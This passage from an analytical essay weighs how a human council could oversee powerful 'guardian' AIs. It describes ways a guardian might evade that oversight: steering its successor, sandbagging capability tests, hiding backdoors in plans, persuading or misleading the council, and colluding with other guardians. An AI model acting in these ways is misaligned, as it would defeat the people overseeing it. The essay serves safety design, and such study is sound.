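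The problem of necessity could arise without bad intent. If the enforcement guardian were blocking attacks on hospitals every day, shutting it down could kill people. The council would still be able to shut it down, but its threat to do so would not be credible. American courts have a similar problem with federal agencies. Judges have threatened agencies with heavy fines and agency heads with prison, but higher courts have stepped in at the last moment to stop them. A council that could only leave a guardian running or turn it off completely would probably leave it running almost every time.

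### Power to appoint and replace

The council might choose which system served as a guardian and replace it if it performed badly. Rost says replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. This seems too strong, since people can replace one AI system with another or return to an older version. In some ways that is easier than replacing an official, who may have allies and cannot be restored to an earlier state.

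But the power to replace a guardian is useful only if the guardian cannot influence the choice of its successor. The AI-development guardian would be an obvious adviser on which new system was safe, and it could recommend one that shared its aims or find faults in every alternative. It must also be unable to cheat on the tests the council uses to judge its work, or to alter the training of the next version. The council would also need a replacement ready to do the job.

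The events in Poland suggest that the guardians should have no influence over appointments to the council either. Suppose the council has 12 members and needs nine to make a decision. If a guardian runs the security checks on new members and finds reasons to delay four appointments, the council cannot rule. If plans may proceed when the council is silent, the guardian could then carry out its own plans without persuading any council member.

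### Required consent, and whether a guardian could steer it

The council could also require a guardian to get its consent before acting. In the running example, only the council may grant a lasting power. This restrains a guardian only if the guardian cannot act without consent, forge it, or obtain it by misleading the council or overwhelming it with arguments.

The best experimental evidence on this risk comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group discussed an unrelated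 topic with an AI.

The human persuaders competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000, except the ordinary participants, who could earn £10. The skilled groups included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
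| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Suppose 20 members of a 100-member council supported a plan and 80 opposed it. If opponents switched at these rates and no supporters switched, the AI would raise support to about 58 votes, a majority, while the human persuaders would raise it to between 39 and 47.

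The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

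In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effects faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. After about four and a half months, they could not detect an effect on donations from either the AI or the human persuaders. This fading would help a council that reviewed a guardian's powers every year, but not one that had already approved something irreversible.

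Unlike council members, these participants were paid members of the public with little at stake, and nobody argued the other side. A council would have more time and would hear from the guardian's rivals. But the experiments used models from early 2026 or before, and a guardian could talk to the same council members every day for years. The results support a real but limited worry that an AI system can steer people without being far more intelligent than they are, since the AI lost its advantage over the best human persuaders when it had to write at their pace.

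### AI advisers for the council

A council that could not follow a guardian's reasoning might use AI advisers of its own. For similar reasons, courts sometimes appoint an outside expert to monitor a disobedient agency. In the debate experiments, a capable critic helped some weak judges if they could test its claims.

The guardians would have to be unable to alter the advisers, make a deal with them or control all the information they receive. The advisers would also need different weaknesses from the guardians, since an adviser built from the same model as a guardian might miss the same dangers. The harder problem is that the council might be no better at judging its advisers than at judging the guardians.

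Council members could come to depend on an adviser because it was usually right. Suppose the adviser judges 98% of plans correctly, a member working alone judges 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether to approve a plan, the adviser is right about 92% of the time. The member would make fewer mistakes by always deferring, so members would have good reason to stop relying on their own judgement. They would then defer even when the adviser was wrong about something disastrous or a guardian had corrupted it.

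Rost discusses a much simpler case of this dependence. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The court let the program inform a sentence but not determine it, and required warnings about its limits. Rost argues that a program like this remains an adviser only while judges can still form an independent opinion. They could in this case, since later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. If the adviser were far better than the judge, formal permission to disagree might make little difference.

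Hamilton's warning about a court that unites with another branch applies here too. A council that always followed its adviser would give the adviser all the council's authority. Anyone who controlled the adviser could then approve lasting powers, order shutdowns and choose new guardians, while the people on the council appeared to be in charge.

### Would these safeguards fail together?

If humans held four separate powers, a guardian would apparently have to defeat all four. If each power independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that all four fail would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But if all four depend on one ability that has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 10.

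Rost's claim that the safeguards on a superintelligent authority would weaken together rests on a shared ability of this kind. His conceptual preprint, from April 2026, compares this imagined authority with existing institutions, in which one safeguard can be weak while the others remain strong. A central bank, for example, can be secretive about its reasoning but still has to justify its decisions to legislators, who can watch inflation and replace the bank's leaders.

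Three safeguards would be weaker against a far more capable authority because they depend on the overseers' ability to judge it independently. Citizens can accept its reasons only if they can follow them, legislators can hold it accountable only if they can judge its performance, and people can contest its decisions only if they can recognise a bad one. Rost expects three other safeguards to weaken for separate reasons: shutdown, limits on the authority's scope, and the ability to cope if it fails.

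No experiment or formal model supports the argument, and it is nearly circular. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for these safeguards to work, so the safeguards fail beyond that point almost by definition. The argument identifies a weakness that the safeguards share, but designers cannot use it to determine how large a gap would be dangerous.

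The evidence about courts suggests that some forms of accountability can work even when overseers know too little to judge well. Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's excuses are true, but their contempt findings still influence its officials. That influence depends on shame, which a guardian AI might not feel.

Rost's argument applies to some of the council's powers better than others. The council has to use its judgement when it gives consent, chooses a replacement or decides whether to trust an adviser, so a guardian that could reliably deceive it might defeat all three powers. Cutting the power supply requires judgement about when to do it, but not about how the guardian thinks. Ending a permission that expires after a month requires no judgement, because the council only has to do nothing. But useful permissions expire too, and a council that renews them automatically loses the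 benefit of expiry.

Rost acknowledges that several AI systems checking one another might change the analysis. A rival guardian could supply some of the judgement that humans lack. The council would still have to decide which guardian to believe, unless the rival could veto the plan on its own.

### Do guardians need to be weaker, or willing?

Some people think that beyond a certain gap in capability, all of the council's powers become what Madison called parchment barriers, limits that exist only on paper. Rost's account of corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown, makes the case for this view. A superintelligent system that accepts correction accepts limits it could overcome. It might do so because it values being correctable, but oversight was supposed to help with the problem of building systems that reliably have the right values. Its design might make escape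 impossible however intelligent it is, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. Or it might be unable to escape, in which case it is less capable than the argument assumed.

The opposing view is that humans may not need anything close to equal ability, because checking is often easier than doing. You might have to try 24 primes in turn to find the two that multiply to make 8,633, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, a council can examine the results of a vaccine trial even if it could never have invented the vaccine.

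This works best when a good result is easy to recognise, and much less well when the council has to make sure that a plan contains nothing harmful. To rule out a hidden danger, the council has to search for it, and the guardian may be much better at hiding things than the council is at finding them. For example, the council could confirm that an operation had disconnected the right building, but might never learn that it had also left the guardian a way back into the network.

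On this more hopeful view, developers can also train guardians to accept correction, so that the council never has to overpower them. Truman could have tried to keep the steel mills, but he thought he should obey. Rost allows that an AI system might similarly conclude for itself that keeping human trust is part of governing well. He also describes Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. Cincinnatus resigned within 16 days, although the office allowed him six months.

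Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could make trouble for him if he refused. Rost thinks the Roman system depended on those conditions, and that emergency powers tend to expand when the conditions weaken. A guardian's willingness to step down would have to come mostly from its training. The council would find that willingness hard to test, because a guardian that accepted correction and one that was waiting for a better opportunity to resist it might behave identically for years.

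The two views are closer than they seem, because guardians can fail in different ways. A guardian might misunderstand its task, rely on bad data or misjudge what people want, and still stop when told. A weak council could correct many such mistakes, since it would only have to notice the harm and give an order. If a guardian tried to avoid correction, the council's legal authority would help very little, and the council would need an off switch that the guardian could not reach or rival guardians strong enough to stop it.

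## What designs could keep unequal guardians in balance?

Guardians can stop a rival that resists correction only if they are strong enough, so designers would need ways to keep them strong enough. Madison proposed to divide the strong branch and fortify the weak ones. Designers of guardian AIs could do both and also limit how capable a guardian becomes, which no constitution can do to a legislature. In the running example, suppose the enforcement guardian has become too strong for the two watching guardians to check.

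### Splitting the strongest guardian

The designers could replace the enforcement guardian with two systems that must both sign every command. In the invented scores used earlier, the enforcement guardian had a strength of 10 in a struggle over machines, and the watching guardians had a combined strength of 5. If each new system has a strength of 5 and one sides with the watching guardians, together they outweigh the other system by 10 to 5. If the two systems stay together, they still outweigh the watching guardians by 10 to 5, so the split doesn't improve the balance.

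The halves therefore need to be able to disagree. Madison wanted the two chambers to be elected differently and to have little connection with each other. For AI systems, this might mean different developers, training data and hardware. The council could also judge one half by the threats it stops and the other by how little damage its operations do. The split requires a second round of analysis before every operation, while the threat continues to grow. It fails if both halves make the same mistakes, or if one half finds a way to act without the other's signature.

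Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides the work much further. Several AI models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while other systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance, and report to people. The enforcement guardian would no longer be a single agent. But people would have to choose each plan, so this design would suit a year-long inspection programme better than the response to an attack that spreads in minutes.

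*AgentCity*, a design from April 2026 for an economy of AI agents with different owners, also keeps a human branch but arranges the other branches differently. The agents debate and vote on rules for each task. These rules become smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that apply their terms automatically. Software carries out the work within those contracts. People judge disputes, and the owner of the agent at fault bears the penalty. The paper's reason for this division is that anyone can read the code the agents produce, even though nobody can see inside their thinking.

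The design also includes a monitoring program that compares an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern, using two independent measures, and freezes work that looks abnormal. The program acts without waiting for human approval, and a panel of at least five people then decides what to do. In the running example, a similar program could halt an operation that strayed from its posted plan. But it might also halt the operations that people need most, since a guardian facing a new kind of emergency would probably behave unusually.

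Another rule bars any agent from winning more than about 63% of the tasks when there are 15 or more agents. The limit is loose, because an agent with 63% would still do more than all the others together.

Nobody yet knows how well the design works. The main experiment was still in progress when the paper appeared, and the only completed tests were pilots with five agents and mock contracts. The plan is to run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four arrangements, ranging from no rules to all three branches. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents join and 20 agents with good reputations leave.

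The comparison varies which safeguards exist but never the relative strength of the branches. The experiment also uses a program with fixed rules in place of human judges, so it cannot show what happens when agents out-argue the people who judge them. The paper concedes that if the human branch is compromised and most agents are hostile, no defence remains.

### Fortifying the weaker guardians

The watching guardians can already block a plan, but they need enough computing power and information to judge it.

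The council could reserve 10,000 chips for the biological guardian and keep them out of the AI-development guardian's control. If the biological guardian needs them for one hour a day, they stand idle for the other 23. Lending them out would use most of that idle time, but the borrower might refuse to return them when the biological guardian needs them. A fixed reserve also becomes less useful over time. If the computing power needed to check plans doubles every four months, the biological guardian will need 80,000 chips after a year. Reserving a share of whatever computing power the enforcement guardian uses would come closer to Madison's principle that defence should be commensurate with the danger of attack.

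The council could also let the biological guardian read the enforcement guardian's early drafts, internal records and training history. A guardian that can see how a plan developed may find a clause that the final text disguises. This works only if the enforcement guardian cannot choose what the biological guardian sees, but an attacker could use the same information to find weaknesses.

### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

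AI companies have begun to strengthen outside overseers in this way. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first arrangement, announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

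OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate for four months whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training based on rewards), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

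Critics thought these terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

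According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so the weaker party can expose obstruction even when it cannot reveal the evidence.

Access can lead to real criticism. In May, before the embedded programmes began, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research. It said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. But METR gained no power to stop anything. In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei went further and called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks.

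The evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. METR takes no payment for this work but has received access and computing credits from AI companies, according to its *Featured Research* page. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two already have a joint business.

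Workload is another difficulty. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. A biological guardian could read far faster. But if the enforcement guardian could negotiate the terms of access, as the companies have, the biological guardian still couldn't read any records it withheld. The council would do better to set those terms before any guardian became strong enough to bargain over them.

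### When access stops helping

Even full transparency may not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a companion to Rost's paper on superintelligent authority, compares six ways of governing technology. They range from rules for sentencing software in US courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and include nuclear inspection as an analogy. Rost argues that every safeguard he examines depends on overseers' ability to evaluate a system independently.

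Disclosure would largely solve the problem for sentencing software, since trained reviewers could understand the program if its owner had to reveal it. Frontier AI models are harder to check. Rost cites research in which they recognised safety tests with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. Someone with full access to such a model's internal parameters and training logs might still be unable to predict what it would do outside the test.

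Rost rates each arrangement on six criteria, including accountability and the power to correct a system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices and can recall them, falls short on one criterion, while the companies' voluntary commitments fall short on all six. But the FDA oversees less capable systems and has much stronger legal powers, and Rost acknowledges that his cases cannot separate the two explanations. The ratings are also one person's judgement.

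His results partly undercut the claim that every safeguard depends on evaluation, because the power to correct or shut down a system seemed to depend more on the design of the institution than on the system's capability. This supports giving the weakest branch powers it can use without understanding the system, and having a guardian of similar ability search for hidden clauses.

### Letting the weaker guardians act together

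The watching guardians might be able to restrain the enforcement guardian together when neither could do so alone. For example, the equipment could limit the enforcement guardian to emergency work for 24 hours if both watching guardians requested it. They would need a link that did not run through the enforcement guardian's networks. They would also benefit from sharing evidence, because if the enforcement guardian spread a new power across forty plans and each watching guardian studied twenty, neither might see the pattern until they combined their findings.

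Requiring agreement makes the remedy less reliable. If each watching guardian recognised a real takeover 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would recognise it only 64% of the time. The enforcement guardian could also block the remedy by winning over just one of them. And as opponents of Madison's joint veto feared, the allies might use their power to dominate. A pause that expires after a day limits this danger if they cannot keep renewing it.

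Rules against collusion could hinder legitimate alliances against encroachment. *AgentCity* looks for voting blocs by comparing how agents rank proposals. Two agents that ranked five proposals at random would produce the same order only one time in 120, so a group with identical rankings stands out. But a legitimate alliance would look much the same. The test would also provide very little evidence if there were only three guardians and they voted only yes or no.

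### Capping capability

If the council limited every guardian's capability, none could become much stronger than the rest, but it would be hard to check that they obeyed. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, whereas a test can show that an AI system has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A guardian could deliberately do badly on a test to appear under the limit.

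Chips and electricity are easier to count, so the council could cap those instead, but better algorithms would still let a guardian do more with the same hardware. The council could also approve a range of updates for each guardian, as the FDA does for AI devices. A manufacturer can specify in advance which updates it may make to a device, and anything outside those limits triggers a new review. Rost thinks the idea could transfer to frontier AI, but he expects it to stop working once a system can game the boundaries. A guardian might make a hundred permitted changes that together gave it an ability nobody had approved.

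Caps also weaken the guardians against outside threats. Suppose the guardians start four times as capable as the most advanced system they police, and outside systems double in capability every four months. If the cap stays fixed, the guardians' lead disappears in eight months. The council would have to raise the cap regularly or impose it on every developer. Enforcing a worldwide cap would add to the duties of the AI-development guardian, which already has the broadest charter.

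Nor would a cap remove the advantage that the enforcement guardian gets from controlling machines.

### Making the guardians depend on one another

Each guardian could control something that the others need. The enforcement guardian already needs a report before it can act and a second signature for its commands. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among people, the state, enterprises and powerful AI systems, and distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Its argument is mainly conceptual, but the distinction is useful for describing what each guardian controls. The enforcement guardian has physical power, and the watching guardians have epistemic power because they control what others know about threats.

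Dependence on reports restrains the enforcement guardian only if it cannot get the information itself. If it can build its own sensors or infer threats from network traffic, it no longer needs the reports. The restraint also depends on how long each guardian can manage without the other. Suppose the enforcement guardian can manage for a month without new reports, but the biological guardian can manage for only an hour without its data link. The biological guardian would then have to give way first in a dispute. The designers could correct this by giving it a separate data link, but that would also make it less dependent on the enforcement guardian.

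These arrangements also make the system more fragile. If the biological guardian broke down, or withheld its reports to win a concession, enforcement against biological threats would stop. A backup source of reports would reduce that risk but also weaken the dependence meant to keep the guardians in check.

### Would equal guardians collude?

Some proposals for guardian AIs assume parity. In one informal version, separate organisations build guardians of similar capability, which monitor one another and must agree before any of them takes a major action. The hope is that a catastrophe would require most of them to go wrong and hide it from the rest. The proposal is speculative, and it would fail if the guardians colluded.

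Drexler argues that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish, superintelligent systems. He identifies six conditions that tend to disrupt it, and the running example meets only some of them:

| Collusion is harder when | In the running example |
|---|---|
| many parties have to take part | There are only three guardians |
| one defector can spoil the scheme | Either watching guardian can block a plan |
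| the parties differ in history and aims | This depends on how the designers build them |
| communication is limited | The guardians must exchange plans, reports and objections |
| decisions are one-off and hard to observe | They deal with one another for years and post their plans |
| the parties lack shared knowledge of their situation | All three know the rules and one another's roles |

His detailed argument is about systems that answer questions. Designers can use a fixed model for each question, so it has no memory of earlier rounds and cannot reward a partner later. They can also add independent critics, any one of which might expose a false answer. A guardian has to remember past threats and work with other guardians, so designers cannot easily apply the same protections to it.

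The Hugging Face incident suggests that large numbers of agents are not enough on their own, since hundreds cooperated in the attack. It is weaker evidence about whether Drexler's full set of conditions would be enough, since the diversity and restricted communication he recommends were missing.

Critics could reply that very capable guardians might bargain at humanity's expense, much as Yudkowsky feared. Suppose, in invented units, that the enforcement guardian gains 10 from permanent control of the internet exchange, while the biological guardian loses 2. The biological guardian gains 10 from unlimited access to laboratories, while the enforcement guardian loses 2. Each would oppose the other's request if it came alone, but if they support both requests, each gains 8. People lose two protections, and neither guardian bears that loss. The AI-development guardian could demand something in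 return for its silence, and the council would then hear no objection.

Parity makes such trades possible, because the others do not need the consent of a guardian that cannot block anything. Drexler's conditions would make the trades harder to arrange and enforce, especially if each plan could cover only one request. More capable guardians might need less communication, since each could predict what the others would accept, and they might also find ways to verify one another's promises. No experiment has tested either side of this argument on systems that capable. The bargain also depends on guardians wanting powers their duties do not require.

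### Deadlock and the cost of a veto

Well-matched guardians may also fail to act. Suppose a dangerous virus is about to escape from a laboratory, and the enforcement guardian plans to destroy the building. The AI-development guardian blocks the plan because the building also houses computers it is using to track a rogue AI. Both have good reasons, and the council cannot meet in time.

International nuclear safeguards have a similar weakness. They have been much better at detecting violations than at enforcing the rules. Inspectors can find a violation, but as Rost notes, a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against an ally. The inspectors' governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the underlying violations.

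A veto is safer where inaction is mostly harmless. If a regulator like the one Amodei proposed wrongly delayed a new AI model by a month, people would usually lose a month of its benefits. But if a watching guardian wrongly blocked a plan to contain a virus, people might die.

Suppose that two watching guardians each block 5% of sound plans by mistake and miss 20% of harmful ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

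| Rule | Sound plans blocked | Harmful plans allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Either guardian can block | 9.75% | 4% |
| Both must agree to block | 0.25% | 36% |

If 90 of 100 plans are sound and 10 are harmful, the first rule would block about 8.8 sound plans and allow 0.4 harmful ones. The second would block about 0.2 sound plans and allow 3.6 harmful ones. If wrongly blocking a plan does no harm, the first rule is clearly better. If it does as much harm as carrying out a harmful plan, the second rule is better, with about 3.8 harmful errors compared with 9.2 for the first.

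A single guardian's veto suits requests for lasting powers because those requests can usually wait. For emergencies, the designers might require both watching guardians to agree before blocking a reversible action. They could also choose a fallback in advance, such as sealing a laboratory that holds a dangerous virus whenever the guardians disagree about destroying the laboratory. But a guardian that preferred the fallback could create a deadlock on purpose, and sealing the laboratory might not contain the virus.

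### Could equal guardians fight?

Equal guardians may be tempted to attack if striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose two guardians each value continued peace at 90 and victory at 100, and the loser gets nothing. Whichever attacks first wins 80% of the time, so attacking first is worth 80. Waiting is worth 90 if the rival remains peaceful but only 20 if it attacks. A guardian therefore does better by attacking first if it thinks its rival is more than about 14% likely to attack, even though both would prefer peace. If each side had a 50% chance of winning no matter who struck first, neither would gain by attacking.

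A much weaker guardian would rarely be tempted to strike first, because it would probably still lose. Parity can therefore create two possible aggressors instead of one. It also makes false alarms more dangerous, since each guardian might treat an unexplained fault as the start of an attack.

Designers could reduce the advantage of a surprise attack by storing backups beyond the guardians' reach and making it slow for one guardian to disable another. Disconnecting a rival would require the council's approval or the agreement of both other guardians. A guardian that can survive an attack may also be harder for people to shut down, so the council would need its own control over the backups.

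### Choosing and combining remedies

Some of these remedies create new problems. For example, a private link between the watching guardians helps them resist a stronger one but also lets them collude secretly. The designers would have to decide which gap was most dangerous and test whether closing it had created another.

| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Split the strongest guardian | Power to act | The parts cooperate or share the same mistakes |
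| Give weaker guardians a veto | Authority to resist | A mistaken block lets a catastrophe happen |
| Reserve computing power | Resources and speed of analysis | The reserve falls behind or fails to arrive |
| Give access to the stronger guardian's workings | Information | The stronger guardian controls the access or adapts to inspection |
| Freeze abnormal operations automatically | Speed of response | The freeze stops an unusual but necessary action |
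| Let weaker guardians act jointly | Combined strength | One defects, or the alliance becomes dominant |
| Cap capability | Differences in rates of improvement | A guardian evades the cap, or outside threats overtake it |
| Make guardians depend on one another | Bargaining power | The stronger guardian finds a substitute or can hold out longer |
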